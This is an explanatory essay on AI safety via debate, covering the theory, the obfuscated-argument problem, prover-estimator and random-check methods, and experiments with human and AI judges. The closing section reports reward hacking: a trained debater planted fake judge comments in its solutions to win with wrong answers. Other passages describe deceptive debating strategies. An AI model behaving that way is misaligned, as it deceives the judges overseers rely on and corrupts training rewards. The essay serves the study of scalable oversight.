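Suppose that Alice gives a false count of the primes below 2<sup>20</sup>, which is about a million. Bob needs 20 rounds to narrow the dispute to one number. In each round, Alice puts her error in one half of the range and counts the other half correctly, so Bob has to pick the false half every time. If he picks the true half even once, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If he picks correctly 95% of the time, and his mistakes are independent, he exposes the lie with probability

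0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36.

| Bob's chance of picking the false half in each round | Lies exposed in 20 rounds | Lies exposed in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

If Bob is right 95% of the time, Alice still gets away with her lie in almost two debates out of three. For the primes below 2<sup>100</sup>, which take 100 rounds, Bob usually fails even if he is right 99% of the time.

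These figures may be too pessimistic, because the later rounds are easier. After ten rounds only 1,024 numbers remain, and Bob might count the primes among them without error. If he can make mistakes only in the first ten rounds, 95% accuracy per round gives him a 60% chance of exposing the lie.

A truthful Alice can lose in the same way. She has to split her total correctly 20 times, and if she gets each split right with probability 95%, a perfect Bob will defeat her in 64% of debates. A longer debate gives the truthful side, whether Alice or Bob, more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough to lose.

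The debater who is losing also has a reason to make the debate more complicated. In Go, a player who is behind may start a large fight that lowers her expected score but improves her chance of winning. Irving and colleagues expect the same in debates that end in a win or loss. This could be useful if the losing debater searches for a subtle argument, but harmful if she tries something misleading. They suggest that the judge could instead award a score between −1 and 1, so that debaters no longer benefit from gambles that lower their expected score.

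### Equal copies, unequal tasks

The proposed remedy for unequal skill is *self-play*, in which one model argues both sides. If the model finds a new way to lie, its copy starts losing, and training then rewards the copy for learning the refutation. But Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees self-play will settle on the best strategy. They describe a possible cycle in which both copies become honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. Training against saved earlier versions of the model can sometimes prevent this.

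Even if training goes well and the two copies have the same ability, their tasks aren't necessarily equally hard. In the prime-counting game, a lying Alice has to hide an error and Bob has to find it. In the discussion with Irving and colleagues, one of the researchers said that a model will in practice be better at one side of an argument than the other, so he didn't regard self-play as a large advantage over debates between people.

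An experiment by Irving and colleagues with images of handwritten digits shows such an imbalance. The same search program played both sides and revealed a few pixels to a judge who couldn't see the rest. It was particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9, or a 5 as an 8. This was probably because the rules let players reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the truthful player couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

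Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair if one side needs more complex arguments than the other. In their simplified model, debaters can only reveal true facts, and the judge has patience for a limited number. Suppose each debater can reveal ten facts. Alice truthfully answers that a laboratory followed all 12 steps of a procedure, and Bob answers that it did not. Alice shows that the laboratory followed ten of the steps, while Bob reveals ten facts about something else. If the judge gives each remaining step a 50% chance, he thinks it only 25% likely that the laboratory followed all 12, so he sides with Bob. Both debaters have played optimally, and Bob's opening answer was the only false statement.

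Different rules would let Alice win. In the prime-counting game, she can make a claim about a whole range at once and leave Bob to find the fault. Here, she could say that the laboratory followed every step, and Bob would have to name one that it skipped. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to the success of debate. So even when the debaters are equally strong, a false claim can win if the rules put the burden of proof on the wrong side, but a designer can sometimes shift that burden to the other side.

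Speaking order can also affect who wins. When Carro and colleagues had models speak in turn, the judge significantly favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as having debaters speak simultaneously, holding two debates with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged speaker extra points. Kovařík and Carey would also reverse the order as a test. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

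Two copies can also differ in what they have worked out. Another commenter in the discussion with Irving and colleagues pointed out that Alice might run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result, and Bob would have no time to repeat it. Bob may also have an advantage if Alice has to state her confidence in many separate points. Even if she is honest and well calibrated, some of her estimates will be too high by chance, and Bob can spend all his time looking for the worst one to attack. One of the researchers was fairly optimistic about finding a rule to prevent this, but the example shows that an honest debater can have the harder side even when she is as able as her opponent.

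### When neither debater knows

The theorem assumes that the debaters can work out every answer. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob knows how many primes there are below 2<sup>20</sup>, though both can count the primes in a range of about a thousand numbers. Alice guesses a total. She then has to guess how many of those primes are in each half of the range, so her number for whichever half Bob challenges is almost certainly wrong. After ten rounds of halving, the range is small enough for Bob to count the primes and prove her wrong. The judge rightly concludes that Alice couldn't defend her number. But if Bob opened with a guess of his own and the judge adopts the winner's answer, the judge still ends up with a wrong number.

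Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. If admitting ignorance were enough, "I don't know" would win every debate. On the vacation question, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks is neither offset by an advantage of Alaska nor impossible to compare with one.

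The formal example is a game that may last longer than the debate. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to settle who wins. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown she was wrong. Otherwise, the judge accepts that the question is too hard.

This gives an honest expert a way to win without bluffing. Goldman's novice might not allow her that if he counts "I don't know" as a failure to answer. But the test still depends on skill, because a weak Bob may fail to win within 100 moves when a better player could have. Alice's admission of ignorance then succeeds when it shouldn't. The reward also doesn't help when both debaters are confident and wrong, since neither has a reason to admit ignorance.

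Irving and colleagues add that a designer could detect only some of these failures. She would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but she might not notice that Alice should have admitted ignorance on a particular question and that Bob was unable to show it.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The theorem resolves the worry about unequal skill for perfect debaters. It does not address the worry about polish, because it assumes a judge who makes no errors. For real debaters and human judges, Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

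*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* treats the claim as a hypothesis about the limit of optimal debate. As debaters get better and judges learn to gauge their skill, a judge could take a debater's failure to refute an argument as proof that the argument is correct. Until then, the debater may just have missed a flaw in it.

Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who are close to optimal will sometimes overlook arguments but won't try to mislead, and they concede that this hope is "far from a solid argument". In the 20-round calculation, a Bob who is right 99% of the time in each round still lets almost one lie in five through. If small errors accumulate like this, verdicts may be far from reliable even when the debaters are close to optimal.

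Carro and colleagues point out that earlier experiments treated the debater with the wrong answer as the liar without checking what it believed. A debater who sincerely believes a falsehood might defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth. So they asked each model 300 questions, repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 on which rewording didn't change any model's view. Then they had the models debate both sides of these questions, with a weaker model as the judge.

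All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they seemed to believe. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the debater's beliefs, it rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. If human readers judge arguments the same way, a well-made argument is a poor sign of sincerity, much as Goldman fears that polish is a poor sign of expertise.

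Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the view that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the support is weak. Their questions had no established right answers, so the experiment couldn't show that true claims beat false ones. In debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, which suggests that its own views (or the relative strength of the two sides) decided many results. The debaters may have tended to share the judge's views, in which case they would have won more often when arguing for their beliefs even if they had argued no better. To separate truth from sincerity, researchers would need questions with known answers and debaters who sincerely believe the wrong ones.

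## Can a truthful debater with limited computing power still win?

A truthful debater with limited computing power can still win, but only if the rules require debaters either to write out their whole argument or to avoid arguments that a few small errors could overturn. Otherwise, a debater with a false claim can split it into so many parts that nobody can find the false one.

### A flaw that nobody can find

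Barnes and Christiano called such arguments *obfuscated* in *Debate update* (2020). In a slightly simplified version of their example, Alice claims that RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits, is prime. Bob can run a quick test that proves it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. Alice splits the numbers that could be its smallest factor into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor.

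Bob knows that she is wrong about one of the ranges, but not which. If he could reliably tell, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, but no known method can find one in a reasonable time. In the prime-counting debate he always knew which half to challenge because he knew the true counts, but here he has to guess. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and this debate would take about a thousand rounds.

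Bob could instead defend his own claim with a proof that his test is reliable. But Alice can make the same complaint about his proof, that some step must be wrong although she doesn't know which. If the judge checks a few steps, he will find no mistake in Bob's argument and almost certainly none in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because Bob might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. But they also constructed false arguments about physics that they could not distinguish from honest ones.

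Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. She can pick any statement that is as likely to be true as false, and argue that it is true and that it implies her conclusion. If her conclusion is false, exactly one of these two steps is wrong. She can then defend each step the same way, which gives four steps with one flaw among them, then eight, and so on.

To Goldman's novice, Alice would seem to have a detailed case, while Bob could only insist that something in it was wrong. Bob would look like the expert who never answers, even though he is right and Alice couldn't have found the flaw herself.

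Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Later researchers designed debates for each case.

### Writing everything out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This is called *doubly-efficient* debate because the truthful debater and the judge both need only a feasible amount of time.

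"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached its answers. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the truthful debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, only slightly more. The judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large *T* is. The truthful debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

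This defeats Alice's trick with RSA-2048. To argue that the number has no smaller factors, she would have to write out a check of more than 10<sup>300</sup> candidates, but Bob's proof is short enough to write down.

However, honest debaters also have to write out everything that a human would need to check. In the earlier example of a large change to a computer program, the system would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, and answer every plausible criticism in advance. To count primes, Alice would have to go through every number in the range, so she would lose the shortcut that the original debate allowed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a powerful AI system might solve a problem in feasible time but be unable to produce any argument short enough for a person to check.

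People don't always agree, so in a second version of the theorem Alice predicts how people would judge each step. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

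The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it can still be very large. Even when a small shift in people's judgments changes the final answer by at most the same amount, the paper's formula requires millions of ratings of the disputed step, though proofs like this often use much larger numbers than a practical system would need.

The main result of *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is that the judge can decide many questions by inspecting very few bits of the transcript.

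Bob's silence still counts against him in doubly-efficient debate, as in Goldman's example. This is reasonable because Alice has written everything down and Bob has had time to check it.

### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a different method, *prover-estimator debate*, in June 2025 and a corrected version in July 2026. Bob only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice doesn't have to write out the whole argument.

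1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into parts, with a rule for combining them. For example, the claim might be true if most of the parts are.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
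5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives each part an answer, and the rule combines these into an answer to the claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. Alice picks one part, and they repeat the process from step 2 with that part as the claim.
7. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

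The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise from round to round.

For example, suppose three laboratories tested a bottle of talc and all three found asbestos. Alice claims that at least two did. Bob, who is dishonest, puts the chance of this at 30%, and Alice says that is too low. If Bob then gives each laboratory an independent 80% chance of having found asbestos, the chance that at least two did is about 90%. This contradicts his earlier estimate of 30%, so Alice can expect to gain.

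To stay consistent, Bob would have to give each laboratory only about a 36% chance of having found asbestos. Alice then picks one laboratory and says that 36% is too low. The judge reads in the laboratory's report that it found asbestos, and Alice gains 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Bob has to correct his estimate at some point or lose when the judge checks it.

Now suppose that Alice makes a false claim with 100 parts, all of which have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says so, and gives each part a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 if the part is true and loses 0.99 if it is the false one. Her average gain is

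(0.99 × 0.01) − (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.

Bob hasn't found the flaw, but Alice can't profit from hiding it.

### Completeness, soundness and stability

The method works for true claims only if Alice can find a stable way to split them. Let *z* be the correct answers to the parts, *z′* a set of answers that may contain errors, and *M* the rule that combines them. The split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

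P(*M*(*z′*) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ ρε.

The chance that the errors change the overall answer is at most ρ times ε, the largest chance of error in any part. This has to hold for every ε, no matter how the errors depend on each other. A lower ρ means the argument is more robust to these errors.

The first example in the table comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the second comes from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The other examples follow from the definition.

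| True claim | Errors that would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, and two-thirds do | A quarter of the supporting studies | 4 |
| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and 50 do | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
| All 100 steps of a proof are correct | Any one step | 100 |
| At least one of ten particles is asbestos, and all ten are | All ten | 1 |
| None of ten particles is asbestos | Any one of the ten | 10 |

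*Completeness* means that Alice can win with the truth. Suppose she can answer every part correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and her splits are ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then, in a debate with *d* levels of splitting, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average against any Bob, on all but at most a fraction 2γ of questions.

*Soundness* limits what she can gain by lying. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff across questions to at most

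P(Alice answers correctly)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

where Bob can make the margin η smaller by doing more work. If Alice gave the wrong answer to half the questions, she could expect only about half of what the truth would earn her.

Soundness doesn't require stability. In the example with 100 parts, Alice's false argument was as unstable as possible, and Bob still lost nothing on average. Stability matters when Alice is telling the truth and Bob is lying. Suppose that all 100 parts are true, but Bob again says that exactly one is false and gives each part a 99% chance of being true. Alice can correctly object that 99% is too low for any part she picks, but she gains only 0.01, because Bob has rejected her true claim by making a tiny error on each of the 100 parts.

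With a two-thirds majority, he couldn't spread his error so thinly across the studies. To make the claim look certainly false, he would have to understate the chance of at least one supporting study by 25 percentage points, and Alice could pick that study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some true claims will lose because their only workable arguments are unstable. Their method can't tell these claims from false ones with equally unstable arguments.

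The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because the paper defined stability using *conditional* probabilities, meaning how likely a part is to be wrong given the answers to other parts. The new definition uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning how likely each part is to be wrong on its own. The difference matters when errors depend on each other. In Bob's estimate, each of the 100 parts has only a 1% chance of being false, but if the other 99 are true, the last one must be false. A limit on conditional changes would not cover that kind of error. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the mistake.

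Even the corrected theorem guarantees soundness only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on a particular one. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts that is about a billion, so a claim about 90 studies would need splits with fewer parts. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter most.

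### When failing to rebut is not a defeat

In Goldman's example, the expert who offers no rebuttal looks worse. In prover-estimator debate, Bob wins if neither debater can locate a flaw, so his failure to rebut Alice doesn't count against him. To win, Alice has to show that one of his doubts is mistaken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss Goldman, so this contrast is an inference from their rules.

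Bob can't win by doubting everything, though. If he gave every part a 50% chance of being wrong, Alice could pick one that she knew to be true and gain 0.5. He needs to estimate fairly accurately how likely her parts are to be wrong.

A novice who reversed Goldman's cue in a courtroom would lack this protection. An expert could say that any of her opponent's 100 steps might be wrong, and she would usually lose nothing by exaggerating. The novice would then have replaced a weak sign of expertise with one that is even easier to fake.

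The novice could more safely distrust arguments that depend on exact weights for many uncertain steps. He may be able to recognize such an argument without understanding its steps, by noticing whether the expert says that all of her points must hold or that most of the evidence agrees. If each of 100 necessary steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

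A two-thirds majority can still be reliable when there is much more doubt about each study. If each study has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that errors overturn the majority is at most 4 × 10%, or 40%. If there were 90 studies and their errors were independent, that chance would be below 0.1%. The 40% limit is much weaker, but it holds even if the researchers all copied each other's mistakes, which is Goldman's main worry about counting experts.

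This rule would also reject some true arguments:

- a long mathematical proof, because one wrong step can ruin it
- a narrow majority, such as 50 papers out of 99
- a claim that something is absent, such as that none of 1,000 particles is asbestos

The last case would matter in a talc trial. The company's claim that no particle is asbestos has a ρ of 1,000 if its expert defends it particle by particle, while a true claim that at least one is asbestos has a ρ of 1. A juror who applied the rule would find it harder to accept the company's argument even if the powder was clean. But he shouldn't treat the argument's weakness as evidence that the powder contained asbestos.

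Honest arguments can also be fragile in less obvious ways. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics and found that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual point to favor the honest side. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

A true claim may have both fragile and stable arguments, and Alice needs only one stable argument. She might rely on several independent laboratories instead of one long chain of tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write computer-checkable proofs for mathematics and use prover-estimator debate for the less exact parts of an argument.

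A novice may also be unable to tell how many steps an argument has. An expert can present 100 uncertain steps as three broad points, which makes her argument look stronger than it is. Under the debate rules, Alice must split the broad points further, but a juror can't make a witness do that.

### Checking a part at random

Li and colleagues found a simpler method for the same kind of stable argument. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities he works out from the argument's structure, and Alice has to defend it.

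Suppose Alice says two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when in fact most do not. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random paper from her two-thirds has at least a one in four chance of being one she is wrong about. If Bob checks ten papers picked independently from her two-thirds, he has at most about a 6% chance of finding no errors, even if he doesn't know beforehand where they are.

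With *d* levels of splitting, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. For ρ = 4 and two levels, that probability is at least 1 in 16, so 72 debates would expose the claim at least 99% of the time. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Each debater does best by following the honest strategy, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better while it treats human judgment as a black box. If ρ is at least some value at every split in an argument, any such method needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human judgments to check the argument. Other black-box methods therefore share prover-estimator debate's trouble with fragile arguments. To avoid it, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

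A novice can copy random checks more easily than Bob's probabilities. The novice could pick a few of an expert's supporting papers himself and ask someone to check them, but he would still need to find a person who could do this and whom he had reason to trust.

For some arguments, the novice might not need a second expert. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed how to check a single AI system when a few wrong answers from the oracle wouldn't change the result. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation that relies on an oracle. A rival expert seems most useful when a single mistake would ruin the argument, because she can point to the mistake if the argument is written out and short enough for her to check.

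### Can the debaters learn to play this way?

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know at first how the judge decides and have to learn from his verdicts over a series of questions. In some cases, debaters with a zero-sum reward could never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperated could do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

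Errors by the judge can make learning much harder. Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right (*d* is any fixed number above 1, not the depth of the debate). If the judge gets *k* debates wrong, every learner makes at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes, so even a judge who is rarely wrong can lead to a high rate of wrong answers. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often real AI systems would meet them.

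## Do truthful debaters win in experiments?

Whether truthful debaters win in practice depends on how actual judges respond to them, which can't be proved by a theorem. Researchers therefore test debate on questions with known answers, comparing judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy alone or with a single adviser.

Some experiments also vary the debaters' skill, usually raising it for both sides together. The judge then becomes more accurate only if the extra skill helps the truthful debater more. If it mainly helps liars look like experts, as Goldman fears, the judge should become less accurate.

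### Pixels, pets and physics problems

In the first experiment, the handwritten-digit game, Irving and colleagues used a small neural network as the judge. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing single pixels of the image. The judge saw only those pixels, which were genuine, though the liar could pick misleading ones.

The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the scores were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test with debaters was fairly strict, because the researchers played a game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked.

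The liar did much better when it didn't have to name a digit in advance and could win if the judge picked any wrong one. In that version, the judge's accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%. But random pixels are an easy baseline to beat, and the experiment didn't test whether more skilled players would make the judge more or less accurate.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. Suppose Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If she is lying about the color, Bob can prove it by revealing a pixel there, so if he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it informally and reported no scores.

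In 2019, researchers at OpenAI moved on to written debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) that dishonest debaters often escaped by being ambiguous. In a talc debate, for example, Alice might say that a sample contains no fibers. When Bob points to a long, thin particle, she says that she meant asbestos fibers. The researchers added a form of cross-examination that lets Bob question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. This dealt with the ambiguity, but the researchers then ran into obfuscated arguments.

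### Quotations the judge can check

Later experiments mostly used short stories. Debaters who have read a story discuss a question about it with a judge who hasn't. Early versions with one or two short turns each failed to make judges more accurate, according to the survey in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Results improved when researchers used stronger debaters and let them quote the story to the judge.

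In these experiments, software marks a quotation as verified if its words appear in the story. The right answer is esoteric for the judge, but the verified quotation is exoteric. It serves the same purpose as page 12 of the laboratory report, except that the debater has a reason to provide it, because the judge may distrust her if she doesn't.

Verifying a quotation confirms its words but not what they mean in context. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain plans to return home, and Alice quotes him as saying "I will be back by spring". The quotation is genuine, but on the next page he tells a friend that he was lying. The judge would never find that page on his own, so he depends on Bob to quote it. The judge can then verify Bob's quotation too, and he needs no expertise to see how it changes the meaning of Alice's.

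The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* were people. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers said that they had hired half of New York University's debate team and that the stories they debated were 5,000 to 8,000 words long. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and both people and weaker models as judges.

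| Experiment | Judge | What the researchers compared debate with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | A single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Answering without the story or any debate | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Answering without the story or any debate | 48% | 76% |

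In both experiments, better debaters made the judge more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compared skilled people with a weaker AI debater and found that judges were more accurate when the people debated. Judges who heard only one adviser were less accurate when the adviser was more skilled. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made their models more persuasive. But according to the talk, their AI judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, so it was unusually easy to fool.

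*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) repeated the test with a judge trained to be better calibrated, so that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. The researchers also trained the debaters to win instead of only instructing them to. The judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points as the debaters improved, but training a lone adviser brought no such gain.

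This is the best experimental evidence against Goldman's worry, but much of the effect may come from the quotations. A truthful debater can usually find more in the story to support her answer than a liar can, and a more skilled one finds it more reliably. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate helps less when the judge can read the passage himself, so some of the benefit may come from showing him the relevant lines rather than helping him assess an argument.

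### When nothing is hidden

Goldman's novice has a different problem: he could read the whole laboratory report and still not know what it shows. Researchers imitate this by giving a weaker judge the whole question and testing whether stronger debaters help it reason.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate with and without information hidden from the judge. Debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters had read. On mathematics, logic and other questions where nothing was hidden, the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did as well answering alone. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in earlier studies.

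*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests why the results vary. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and both models' arguments. The paper tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, using a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions, but made no difference in the other two.

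In those two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts by one of these judges and found that it had worked through the problem in at least two-thirds of cases when only one side spoke, but in less than a third when it also heard a critic. It summarized the critic's view as testimony when it should have verified it. In Goldman's terms, the judge gave up the direct justification it could have had and relied on a critic with no more expertise than its own.

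Further rebuttals also added almost nothing. Judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without them, and the critic's first statement accounted for the whole gain. Dialectical superiority in Goldman's sense takes several rounds to show, but these judges seem to have gained from a single good objection they could check, regardless of who argued better overall.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so the experiment partly tests the value of a second opinion. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post, acknowledges in its discussion that the researchers' form of debate wasn't adversarial.

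### Advisers who are usually right

Many experiments compare debate with an adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. But people who consult an AI system in practice usually get the system's own best answer, an arrangement that *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* calls open consultancy. If that answer is right on 75% of questions, a judge who always accepts it scores 75%, which is much harder for debate to beat.

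*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could overcome confirmation bias. The study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers saw the answer chosen by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and knew that the model was usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written.

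GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it, so their research left them no more accurate than if they had just believed GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, they became more confident in its answer after doing their own research. They moved toward its wrong answers less than toward its right ones, but the difference was too small to make them more accurate than GPT-4.

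The freelancers' notes help explain this. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. One wrote that there was no information against the answer, so the AI had to be correct. A debate judge who takes Bob's silence as support for Alice's claim reasons in a similar way, but the freelancers had no opposing debater to point out mistakes, and they weren't good at finding mistakes in surgery or law themselves.

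This experiment didn't test debate, since nobody argued for the other answer. In a smaller preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some people one argument for each side, with no replies, and also let them chat with a model. These people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted and 75% for the model alone. The researchers say that their null results apply only to such simple methods, and that stronger ones might do better. But they knew of no published test with human judges in which any method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

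### People who start out wrong

A judge who already has an opinion may use a debate to confirm it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who held either mainstream or skeptical beliefs and found that two opposing AI advisers helped them more than a single adviser did.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger set of experiments from October 2026, with 507 human verdicts. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, in three turns of up to 100 words each, with no hidden text to quote from.

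The share of judges who picked the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among judges who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate result is encouraging because the debaters knew far more than the judges and nobody supplied verified quotations, but it is modest. A coin toss would get 50%, and the two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance with about 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other. The improvement among judges of debates is stronger evidence than that difference.

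Combining verdicts helped more. When the researchers grouped the judges and took a vote that gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question added nothing. Confident judges were also right more often. Of all the human debate verdicts the researchers pooled, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. Only about a quarter of the verdicts were that confident.

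AI judges gave a much less consistent picture.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the drop for Gemma was too large to be. The same debaters argued before all three judges, so the difference comes from the judges themselves. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, it picked the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. It seems to have found support for its belief in the debate, even though the debate included the case against it.

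The experiment kept the debaters' skill fixed, so it can't show whether human judges would do better or worse with stronger ones.

### Debaters who learn what the judge likes

A debater who has trained against a judge for a long time is a harder test, because she can discover weaknesses that no instruction would have told her to exploit. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a system learns to earn its reward without doing the task well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents it. (RLAIF is training in which another AI system supplies the reward.)

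Alice solved mathematics problems, and Bob argued that her solutions were wrong. Both were copies of one model and trained together. The judge was a weaker model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. It saw each problem, solution and critique, and could check any step it could follow.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to win with wrong answers. She inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into her solutions. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for matching the answer key. Bob raised the peak only slightly, but with him her accuracy stayed near its peak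 instead of falling as training went on.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but during training she began solving the problems correctly instead, because that was an easier way to win. This supports the idea that the truth is easier to defend, at least in mathematics and when the pressure to lie is mild.

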